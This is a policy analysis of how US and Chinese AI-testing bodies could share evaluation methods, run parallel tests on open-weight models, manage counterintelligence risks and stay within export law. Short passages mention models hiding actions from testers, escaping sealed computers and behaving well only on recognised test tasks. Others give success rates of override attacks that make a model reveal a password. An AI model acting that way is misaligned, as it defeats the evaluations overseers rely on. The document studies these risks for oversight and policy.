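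Loss-of-control tests are probably the least sensitive for rivals to share. Guest and Williams's lower-risk topics include technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. Neither government wants its own models to escape its control, and knowing how often an American model hides its actions from a tester would not help China attack the United States. But a test of whether a model can break out of a sealed computer is partly a hacking test, so its score should be treated like a cyber score.

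The main difficulty in sharing tests of model behaviour is that the tasks may leak. Later models may then learn them in training and behave well only when they recognise them. Evaluators in the two countries could share test designs but write their own tasks, so that one leak would not spoil both countries' tests.

### Why the classified cyber benchmark is in the last tier

The classified benchmark that the June executive order requires does badly on all three questions. Its threshold marks the level of hacking ability at which American officials start to worry, so a foreign intelligence service that knew it could infer what those officials think their networks can withstand, and perhaps what American hackers can already do without AI. The scores would show how close each American model was to the threshold before its release. A rival that had the tasks could train its own models on them.

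A domestic developer might also use the details to adjust a model to stay just below the threshold and avoid the government's early review. The White House order still lets agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the voluntary scheme depends on American developers' cooperation, so the agencies have a reason to share with them that doesn't apply to a Chinese institute.

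A cyber exchange is still possible. American officials could explain the parts of the process that the published order describes, and the two sides could use a public test such as ExploitBench, which covers 41 browser flaws, as a worked example.

### Where the tiers fail

Details that are harmless individually can reveal capabilities when combined. Suppose that over a year an American evaluator tells a Chinese one three things, each of which looks safe: half of its hacking exercises are easy, a quarter are medium and a quarter are hard; it calculates its 95% confidence intervals with the standard formula; and a released model scored 82.5%, give or take 11.8 percentage points. (The figures are invented.)

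The Chinese evaluator can now work out the number of exercises in the test, which is about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*² for a score *p* and a margin *h*. Here that gives 40, so the model solved 33. If all the exercises it failed were hard ones, it solved all 20 easy exercises, all 10 medium ones and about 3 of the 10 hard ones. The American evaluator meant to share only an overall score, but has also revealed roughly how the model did on the hardest exercises.

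Questions can reveal as much as answers. The British institute found in May that its estimates of hacking ability became unreliable once models solved nearly all of the hardest tasks. An American tester who asked a Chinese colleague how to handle the same problem in biology tests would disclose that some model had become very good at them. Guest and Williams warn that a developer who mentions having started to red-team for a particular danger, or a delegation that keeps bringing up bioweapons, can give the same impression, rightly or wrongly. Conversations between staff are riskier than documents because nobody can review the questions in advance.

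Withholding a result can be revealing too. If CAISI normally shared ratings but refused to share one model's, the Chinese side would guess that the result was alarming. CAISI could avoid this by deciding before it runs the tests which kinds of results to share, and sticking to that decision even when a result is harmless.

Items can also move between tiers over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy might have been worth hiding when Sol was the best American model, but there is much less reason to hide it now that two newer models have succeeded. Tasks become safer to share once every model can solve them. Evaluators can share an item more widely later but can't take back what they have already shared, so it makes sense to start cautiously and review the list every few months.

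A reviewer who checks each item separately will therefore miss some leaks. The reviewer needs a record of everything the other side has already received and what it could find in public. In Washington, the reviewer would have to know both CAISI's work and the NSA's, and the June order doesn't give anyone that job.

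## How could both sides test the same model and compare results?

CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test the same open-weight model, so neither would have to show the other a secret system. Matching scores would give each side some reason to trust the other's results, and finding the cause of any differences would show each side how the other tests.

Friendly governments have run exercises like this since 2024. Their experience suggests that the scores will not match the first time.

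### Three exercises without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science about a year later (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese institute took part in the network's three joint exercises.

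The network described its first exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject | Languages |
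|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, multilingual knowledge | 14, in one of three tests |
| Early 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards | 10, including Mandarin |
| Mid-2025, first strand | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | One closed, one open-weight | Agents that leak data or commit fraud | 9, including Mandarin |
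| Mid-2025, second strand | UK, EU, Australia | Two open-weight | Hacking exercises | Not varied |

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the other two. It has stayed in the network, and NIST reports that CAISI hosted a members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The hacking strand also used CAISI's version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks. CAISI posted the code on GitHub, so a Chinese institute could run it too.

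A test can also involve just two countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether AI agents mishandle sensitive data.

### Choosing the model and the tasks

Choosing a model is mostly a political problem. If CAISI proposed a Chinese one, the joint test would look like another of its assessments of "adversary systems". A French model such as Mistral Large might suit both sides better, because neither would be evaluating the other country's industry.

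The two bodies also need identical copies of the model. Developers publish several versions of a model, and testers often run a compressed ("quantised") copy that needs less memory and can give different answers. The network listed version, quantisation, hosting and hardware among the choices that can change a result. Before testing, the two bodies could compare digital fingerprints of the files they downloaded to check that they match.

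Public, harmless tasks are enough for a first round. If the model saw some of them in training, both bodies' scores rise together, which matters little when the aim is to compare the bodies. The tasks' difficulty matters more. In the hacking strand, both models succeeded on only about 10% of attempts at Cybench, but on more than half of attempts at an easier set called InterCode. Tasks like InterCode's would be more useful for comparing two testers, because they leave room for one to score noticeably higher or lower than the other.

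A trial run would catch broken tasks. One InterCode task listed the file to read as encrypt.txt when it was actually encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues blame the error for four failures in ten attempts. Other tasks required downloads that the testers' sealed machines couldn't make. Laboratories in Beijing and Maryland may not be able to reach the same websites, so each task should come with all the files it needs.

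The hacking strand allowed ten attempts at each task. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough. A single attempt would be too few, since one model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others. The two bodies must also agree in advance whether to report the average success rate or to count a task as solved after one success.

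### Two rounds, run separately

*Best Practice* (2026), the current guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that the decision to use the same prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

An American and a Chinese body could test the same model twice. In the first round, they would use identical prompts, tools and time limits to check that they can get the same score. In the second, each would elicit the model's abilities with its usual methods, and the gap between their scores would measure the effect of using different methods.

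A reading-comprehension test in the 2024 exercise worked much like the second round. Three teams tested the same model on the same benchmark. The British team gave the model basic instructions and scored 73.3. Singapore's team added four worked examples and scored 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt and scored 82.7.

The second round is more informative but easy to spoil, because a body that wanted to hide its best technique could use a mediocre prompt and report the result honestly. Each side could therefore learn something about the other's skill from a high score, but very little from a low one.

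Each body should write down its method before it starts, a practice called pre-registration that the network suggested after the 2024 exercise. The two should also exchange results at the same time, so that neither can adjust its settings until its score matches the other's.

### What to exchange

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers a starting point for an agreed reporting format. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. CAISI has also published a reporting template.

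To explain a gap between their results, the two bodies should record, for every attempt at every task, whether the model succeeded, why the attempt ended and everything the model wrote. The Canadian guidance would reserve sensitive details for trusted recipients, such as members of the network, which does not include a Chinese institute. But if the model and tasks are public, there should be little to withhold.

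The 2024 exercise shows why the full record matters. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2%, almost the same as the American one.

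The teams' technical experts met every week to do this. American and Chinese testers could not debug software at that pace through an official dialogue held every few months, so they would need permission to talk directly between sessions.

### A gap of 14 points

Suppose each body draws 100 tasks from the same large pool and gives the model one attempt at each. One body finds 62% success and the other 48%. (The figures in this example are invented.) The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

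√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of 14, so it runs from about 0 to 28 points. The real gap could be almost nothing, or twice what the bodies measured.

Checking whether the two scores' own intervals overlap, as some readers would, is a crude test of whether the scores differ. The Canadian guidance uses this approach for scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, which may not reflect any real difference. In the invented example, the intervals of about 52–71% and 38–58% clearly overlap, although the gap between the scores is right at the edge of what chance would explain.

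The bodies could narrow the interval by using 400 tasks each, which would halve the standard error. Giving the model the same 100 tasks in both laboratories would require fewer tasks and prevent either body from getting an easier set by luck. Suppose the model solves 44 tasks in both laboratories, 34 in neither, 18 only in the first and 4 only in the second. The scores are still 62% and 48%, but only the 22 tasks with different outcomes provide evidence about the gap. If the laboratories' methods were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either laboratory, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen about once in 230 tries. The standard error falls to about 4.5 points and the interval becomes roughly 5 to 23, so the bodies can be fairly confident that chance alone does not explain the gap.

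Using the same tasks helps less when the model solves very different ones in each laboratory. If it had solved 32 tasks only in the first laboratory and 18 only in the second, the gap would still be 14 points and the standard error would still be about 7. Repeated attempts would then help by averaging out the model's randomness.

To find the cause, each body could run the other's test software on its own computers, after inspecting it. The results might look like this:

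| | First body's software | Second body's software |
|---|---|---|
| First body's laboratory | 62% | 49% |
| Second body's laboratory | 61% | 48% |

The gap here depends on which program is used, so the cause must be in the prompts, tools, limits or scoring rather than in the computers or the copies of the model. If both programs had given scores of about 62% in the first laboratory and 48% in the second, the bodies would check the model files and the hardware instead.

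The software both elicits answers and scores them, so the bodies still have to separate the effects of the two steps. Each could score the other's saved answers. If the second body's 48% rose to 60% under the first body's scoring, the second body's software had failed to credit tasks the model solved. If the score stayed at 48%, the difference would come from elicitation.

After that, the bodies could change one setting at a time, as the testers in the hacking strand did. Most changes mattered little, which somewhat surprised Seah and colleagues. Adding general reasoning instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success rates. Prompts had a large effect in the 2024 reading test, but probably because the Americans had tailored theirs to that test. An American and a Chinese body looking for the source of a gap between their results should first check for that kind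 of tailoring.

### Testing in English and Chinese

If the American body tested in English and the Chinese body in Chinese, they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the laboratories or the languages. The network designed its second exercise partly to find out how translating a prompt changes the result, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

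The language of a test can have a large effect on the results. Japan's team tried prompts that attempt to override a model's instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. These attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English against one model, and 33% in Japanese and 23% in English against the other. Across all the harms in Singapore's tests, the differences were smaller, with other languages within about 10–15% of the English results, though the models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages.

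With no Chinese institute in the network, Australia's team analysed the Mandarin results. Both models did better in English than in Mandarin, where several types of attack succeeded more than half the time.

Most of these differences come from the models rather than the graders. Vij and colleagues found that in more than 80% of cases where an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the model had given genuinely different answers. Graders accounted for some of the rest. When a model repeated a password that was already in the prompt, the Chinese-language grader counted it as a successful attack and the English-language grader did not.

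Many evaluators use one AI model to score another's answers, which further complicates comparison. In the second exercise, the automatic grader disagreed with human graders on 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In the third, two automatic graders were usually more lenient than humans, but stricter in Mandarin. If two bodies relied on automatic graders without human checks, they could report a difference between languages that came from the graders rather than the model being tested.

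Translation can also change the task. In a prompt about forging handwriting, the Malay translators used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. The network's testers recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but a heavily adapted prompt becomes a different prompt, and this problem has no perfect solution.

Each body could write half of the tasks in its own language and translate the other's half. Both would then run every task in both languages, and native speakers from each side would check the translations and grade a sample. This would help CAISI, whose predecessor gave Llama 3.1 worked examples only in English when testing it in 14 languages in 2024. The network concluded from that exercise that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

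### What the test cannot show about closed models

An American and a Chinese body might get identical scores for an open-weight model such as Mistral Large but very different ones for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because a technique that works on one model can fail on another. In the hacking strand, more random output (a higher "temperature") lowered one model's success rate but didn't affect the other's.

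Outsiders usually reach a closed model through its developer's service, so the two bodies can't compare file fingerprints to confirm that they are testing the same model. The developer could update the model between their tests without either knowing. The developer also decides whether testers get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The network's third exercise did include a closed model, so a parallel test through a public service is possible, but it would mainly show what the model does for customers.

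Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation. The American and British institutes had that cooperation for their joint test of o1, but they had access for only a limited period. Although their countries are close allies, they divided up the work, running what NIST calls "separate but complementary tests" instead of both running the same ones.

A parallel test also does not show how each body tests its own country's unreleased models. A body could follow the agreed method carefully on a public model and use a weaker method at home, which would be a serious problem for any treaty that relied on such tests.

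## What are the counterintelligence objections, and what are the replies?

Counterintelligence officials, who protect secrets from foreign intelligence services, would worry about an exchange between CAISI and a Chinese testing body because it would bring specialists who know unreleased American models into regular contact with a rival. Rules about who attends and what they may say would remove much of this risk. Those rules would do less to prevent one side from gaining more than the other, and almost nothing to stop either government from using the exchange to bargain over chips. Chinese officials have similar worries about the Americans, and some of those worries are well founded.

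### Recruitment and dinner conversation

CAISI probably employs dozens of people, and only some of them test unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know what those models can do must first find out who the testers are. A meeting gives the service names, job titles and an excuse to write again. Months later, someone could approach a delegate who has debts or a grievance, perhaps with an offer of well-paid consulting.

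Most delegates would refuse to sell a secret, but a skilled questioner may be able to piece one together from casual conversation. Counterintelligence officers call this elicitation, a word evaluators also use for getting the best performance out of a model. For example, a visitor might have dinner with three American testers on different evenings. One complains about working weekends since August, another mentions that the team has just hired a virologist, and the third says that a report went to the lawyers last week. None of them has disclosed anything secret, but the visitor can guess that a new model did alarmingly well on biology tests.

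One reply is that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so a few supervised meetings would add little risk. This reply is weak because a CAISI tester, unlike most university co-authors, may know how an unreleased model performed on a weapons test.

A better safeguard is to choose and brief the delegates carefully. CAISI could send people who have never worked on the classified cyber benchmark or on unreleased models, warn them how recruiters operate and require them to report any later contact. These delegates could still explain how to calculate a confidence interval or how many attempts to give a model. They would be much less useful in a joint test, which needs people who know the details and would have them talking to their counterparts every day.

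### The Nvidia affair

A scandal at Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, has made the worry about recruitment a central issue in national politics. At the end of October, The New York Times reported that an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia denied the report (ABC News, *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted*, 2026).

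The executive is Alice Huang, who is not related to him. NDTV's *Nvidia Controversy Explained* summarises reports that US officials believe she may have passed information to the Chinese government, and that a classified American memo raised questions about her alleged connections with China's Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry calls the spying allegations "entirely groundless".

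Nobody has proved the allegations. Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged a romantic relationship with her, told two House committees on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026) also reports that US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024 over possible export-control violations. Huang said that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

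According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), the FBI has assessed that American intelligence does not show Alice Huang to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. Xinhua also reports that the CIA said the available reporting does not clearly show that she held or passed on sensitive national-security information, and that the US attorney general said his department had reached no conclusion. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and its article argues that the allegations lack evidence, so these statements are best read as its account of the American agencies' views.

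The affair involves a private relationship and a chip company, so it is poor evidence about the risks of a supervised meeting between testers. It does suggest that early warnings matter. On 3 December senators asked why Alice Huang's close access to Jensen Huang had not raised alarms (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*). He replied that officials had never warned him about her. A delegate to an official exchange would get such a warning before the first meeting.

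The political effect is probably larger. An American tester who accepts a dinner invitation in Shanghai now has to consider that a Senate committee might ask about it, and a cautious manager may decide to send nobody. So far the affair has not stopped the two governments from talking. Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices on 10 November, while Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive. After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had not discussed the allegations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

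### What a question gives away

A Chinese tester might ask how CAISI scores attempts to escape from a sealed computer because a Chinese model has just escaped from one, or because the tester's institute has no test for this and wants one. Knowing the reason would show Washington either what China fears or what it cannot yet do.

Some former American officials see this as a reason to hold talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". Chow also quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument has merit, but she was talking about AI dialogue in general, and Chinese officials can learn by listening too.

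Which side would learn more from an exchange depends on what each can already find out without one. CAISI can download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese testers cannot examine a closed American model with its safeguards switched off. A Chinese delegation would therefore have more to learn about American models, while an American delegation would have more to learn about Chinese testing methods.

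Knowing what Chinese evaluators have not tested could be valuable to Americans. If a Chinese institute admitted that it had never tested whether criminals could hijack AI agents, CAISI could check Chinese models for that weakness before American companies adopted them. But American military hackers would also learn from the admission where to look for a way into Chinese systems, and the institute could not control which of the two groups heard about it.

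A fixed questionnaire would hide most of what a delegation's questions reveal. If both delegations answer the same agreed list at every meeting, nobody learns anything from which questions come up. The list would probably work well for written answers, but it would work less well in conversation, because the follow-up questions are usually the informative ones.

### Where the knowledge goes after a meeting

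China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anything an American tells a Chinese professor may therefore reach the security services, even if the professor does not want to pass it on.

The armed forces also look for useful research themselves. Asia Society's analysts describe groups under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The commission set up these groups in 2018, and they have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. The analysts add that research institutes linked to the police and state-security systems may take part when AI overlaps with cyber operations.

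Asia Society's analysts identify only one of CnAISDA's six members as being on the US Entity List, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government added in 2025. Excluding the academy from meetings would be simple, but CnAISDA is a network, so a document given to Tsinghua, another member, could reach the academy the same day.

Checking the other side's delegates would not solve this problem either. According to Bucknall and colleagues, governments already ask academics who work with partners in rival countries to check whether those partners have military links or appear on sanctions lists. These checks can rule out an obviously bad partner, but they cannot show where a good partner's notes will end up.

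American officials could instead assume that China's security services will read everything, and share only what they would be willing to give those services directly. It would then matter much less whether a particular Chinese scientist is trustworthy. Officials could share definitions, reporting forms and statistical methods, partly because CAISI has already published many of its own, but not new elicitation techniques or unpublished attacks on safeguards. This reply is strong for a modest exchange, but it also gives officials a good reason not to agree to a more ambitious one.

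The objection is also too simple in counting every transfer to the Chinese state as a loss. China's public security ministry regulates companies' network security and increasingly works on weaknesses in AI systems. If American testers have a good method for checking whether AI agents stay inside the systems they are permitted to use, Americans benefit when Chinese regulators use it.

### Who gains more?

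A leader may refuse to cooperate because the follower would gain more. Bucknall and colleagues write that the follower could apply the results of the joint work, or pick up knowledge and resources that the leader supplied for the project.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains why safety work carries this risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for controlling how models behave, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It would work equally well whether the raters rewarded respect for individual freedom or loyalty to the Communist Party. Even interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be particularly valuable to Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips.

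RAND also worries that better safety could encourage riskier use, just as a driver with good brakes may go faster. More controllable AI would be easier for China's military to adopt. If the AI were still unreliable, it could start a crisis that no commander wanted.

An obvious reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts some of this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Earlier tests allow a rough estimate of how much. The British institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. At that pace, the American models could complete tasks about 3.3 times as long as DeepSeek's could (2^(8/4.7)). If a shared technique saved Chinese developers one month, the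 ratio would fall to about 2.8, and five such techniques would reduce it to about 1.6. The one-month saving is hypothetical, and the two estimates come from different sets of tests. One leak would not eliminate the American lead, but a generous exchange that ran for years might.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants to pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls that widen the American lead. He argues that the lead would let Washington choose the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also supports tighter controls and, according to Domino Theory, argued in May that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products with less safety work. Bessent said the same month that he did not think the two sides would be having these discussions if China were far ahead.

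The main reply to these objections is that the United States also benefits when Chinese models are safer. Americans can download Chinese models, and so can criminals who attack Americans. If a Chinese developer uses an American method to discover that its model helps people make pathogens, and delays the release, the benefit to the United States could easily exceed any advantage it gave up. The size of the benefit depends on whether Chinese developers act on such results, and there is little public evidence that they do.

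RAND still suggests that the United States talk with China about risk-management frameworks, the warning signs that should trigger extra precautions, and how to report incidents. It notes that all three Chinese regulations on AI systems then in force required some form of incident reporting, so Americans could learn from China's experience. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes a little further and supports "limited and strategic sharing" of information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect dangerous capabilities. It would leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial dialogues. Both positions are compatible with an exchange about testing, as long as American officials treat new elicitation techniques as valuable and do not share them merely as a courtesy.

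### Copying, chips and bargaining

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can be much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the campaigns had probably taken place with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

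A critic could say that an exchange would reward this behaviour by treating China as a responsible partner. CnAISDA would benefit in particular, because regular meetings with CAISI would strongly support its claim to be China's AI safety institute.

The concern about giving CnAISDA standing is easy to reduce, since CAISI's staff could meet Chinese testers inside the government dialogue without recognising CnAISDA as their counterpart. Not everyone in Washington thinks an agreement would reward Beijing. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in development.

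Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said the proposed channel for reporting AI incidents required the two sides only to acknowledge that they shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. His argument is weaker for exchanges of testing methods, because these require a government to repeatedly explain how its experts work, while reporting an incident mainly requires it to say that something went wrong.

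It is harder to prevent either government from using the talks to bargain. McGuire thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. A Chinese delegation could, for example, hold back its testers until Washington relaxed a chip restriction. Sebastian Mallaby, who favours trading looser chip controls for a safety pact, would consider a similar arrangement sensible.

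In November, at least, Washington did not relax its controls to protect the talks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide a company headquartered in China with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

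*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. That should reassure people who fear that the dialogue's supporters will make concessions on chips. But it also means Chinese negotiators can raise chips with the same officials who decide whether CAISI may talk to them.

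If testers had no authority to discuss export controls, they could keep the subject out of their meetings. But Bessent or his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, could still suspend the meetings to gain leverage on another issue.

### What Beijing suspects

A Chinese security official could make the same argument about people and institutions, with at least as much evidence. The NSA director, who also commands the military's hacking force, US Cyber Command, decides which American models the June executive order covers. CAISI works with the agencies that carry out that order. A Chinese tester who described a weakness to CAISI should assume that American military hackers might hear about it.

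Recruitment is also a risk for the Chinese. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to share secrets. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper, where officials in Beijing could read it.

China would take a larger risk than the United States by discussing how its models' safeguards fail. A Chinese developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an attack that CAISI learned about in a meeting could keep working for years. An American company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix a weakness for all its users at once.

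Chinese commentators write more about US motives than about spying. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted in Asia Times, called Trump's overture a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and predicted that Washington's strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. The chip rule that followed the elections supports that prediction. The claim about an election tactic is weaker, because the dialogue continued after the vote and Trump talked about "joint guardrails" more than two weeks later. Chen also suspects that Washington wants global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind.

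George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards the Americans' "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. American officials have given Beijing reason to think so. McGuire's proposal to use a wider lead to push China to accept American rules is close to what Chen Xia fears, and Bessent says American labs must stay ahead. A Chinese tester might reasonably ask whether CAISI wants to make Chinese models safer or to collect reasons for restricting them.

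CAISI could answer part of this objection by promising not to use anything from the exchange in its published assessments of Chinese models. But it could not make that promise on the NSA's behalf, and Chinese officials could not check whether CAISI had kept it.

### Rules for the meetings

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates without access to secret tests | Recruitment, careless remarks | The best experts stay at home |
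| Questions and answers agreed beforehand | Revealing questions | Little room to follow up |
| Meetings in a third country | Surveillance by the host | Delegates can still record each other |
| Exchange in writing only | Nearly all personal contact | Slow, and poor for solving technical problems |
| Open publication of shared software | Hidden tampering | Anyone can use it |

The software rule addresses a risk that remains even when participants are careful about what they say. Evaluation programs often run on the same computers as valuable models, so a hostile partner could hide code in a shared program to copy files or alter scores. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The same approach would suit shared test software, and each side could then inspect the program and run it on a separate machine.

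A written exchange is the safest choice for a first round because officials can review every sentence before it is sent. But when two scores disagree, finding the cause may require weekly calls or meetings, and letters that take a month to clear are a poor substitute. American and Chinese testers could discuss problems with public models on scheduled calls, with a note-taker on each side and no private messages.

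Paul Triolo told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The same is probably true of testing, since a single leak would give opponents in either capital a reason to end the exchange. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that starts with easy information-sharing and moves on to deeper cooperation. Each step would need its own security review, because delegates will find it harder to refuse a request after a year of cordial meetings.

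Too much caution is also risky. RAND argues that the United States should get to know Chinese specialists now, because a crisis may later require cooperation between people who have some reason to trust each other. The personal contact that builds this trust also gives intelligence recruiters an opportunity, so no set of rules can remove the recruitment risk without losing some of the trust. A reasonable compromise would be for each government to name two or three people for these exchanges, keep them in the job for several years, and require a report of every contact.

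## What would US and Chinese law allow evaluators to share?

American export law would let CAISI give a published test to any of CnAISDA's members, including the one on the Entity List. Unpublished methods are harder to share, and officials could share almost nothing that is classified, that concerns nuclear weapons or that a developer told them in confidence. Chinese testers face vaguer laws, so they would want written approval before saying much. Both sides would need permission from their superiors for a modest exchange, but they wouldn't need new legislation.

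### When a conversation is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as goods. The underlying statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, a program or another technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

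Some of what evaluators know falls outside this definition, and BIS does not regulate information that isn't technology. For example, people don't need an agreed meaning of "threshold" to build or run a model. Advice on elicitation comes closer to meeting the definition, because it helps people use a model and perhaps improve it.

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person can export technology without sending anything abroad. Explaining it to a foreigner or letting them read source code on a screen counts as a release. If the release happens in the United States, BIS treats it as an export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rules also apply to releases abroad, so moving a meeting to Geneva would not avoid them. A Chinese citizen on the staff of the British institute could count as a Chinese recipient.

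A release needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one for that item, recipient or use. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and labels everything else it regulates EAR99. An unpublished EAR99 document can go to many foreigners without a licence, but not to an institution on the Entity List.

### Published tests, drafts and standards

Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the regulations once anyone can obtain them and pass them on freely. Posting them on the internet or presenting them at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The rule was still in force in mid-August 2026, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations.

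The exclusion also covers some work before publication. Researchers may send a draft they intend to publish to foreign co-authors or reviewers, and results of basic research that scientists plan to publish are exempt too. A federal agency can review its own scientists' papers before publication without losing the exemption, which helps CAISI. But if an agency decides to keep a result to itself, BIS can regulate it again.

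Work on standards has its own exclusion, which may suit an exchange best. It covers EAR99 technology that people release while developing a standard they intend to publish. BIS counts procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard as standards work. If CAISI and a Chinese institute drafted a public standard for reporting test results, their staff could probably discuss unpublished material the drafting required.

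Apart from the limits on what Americans can share, BIS regulates their support for chemical and biological weapons programmes and for some foreign military-intelligence work. A CAISI tester who gave a published biology test to a Chinese university would be in a very different legal position from one who helped a military laboratory use it.

### What an Entity List entry changes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List because of its alleged work for the Chinese military. BIS requires a licence for every regulated item that goes to the academy, including EAR99 items, and presumes that it will refuse applications. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply. But the listing does not forbid contact. American testers could meet the academy's staff to discuss published tests or draft a standard, because neither activity involves regulated items.

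The entry complicates sharing anything unpublished with CnAISDA. If CAISI sent a guide to all the network's members, it would probably need a licence because the academy is one of them. Sending it to Tsinghua alone would help only if CAISI had no reason to expect Tsinghua to pass it on. The academy is unlikely to come off the list soon, because an interagency committee can add an entry by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote (BIS, 2025).

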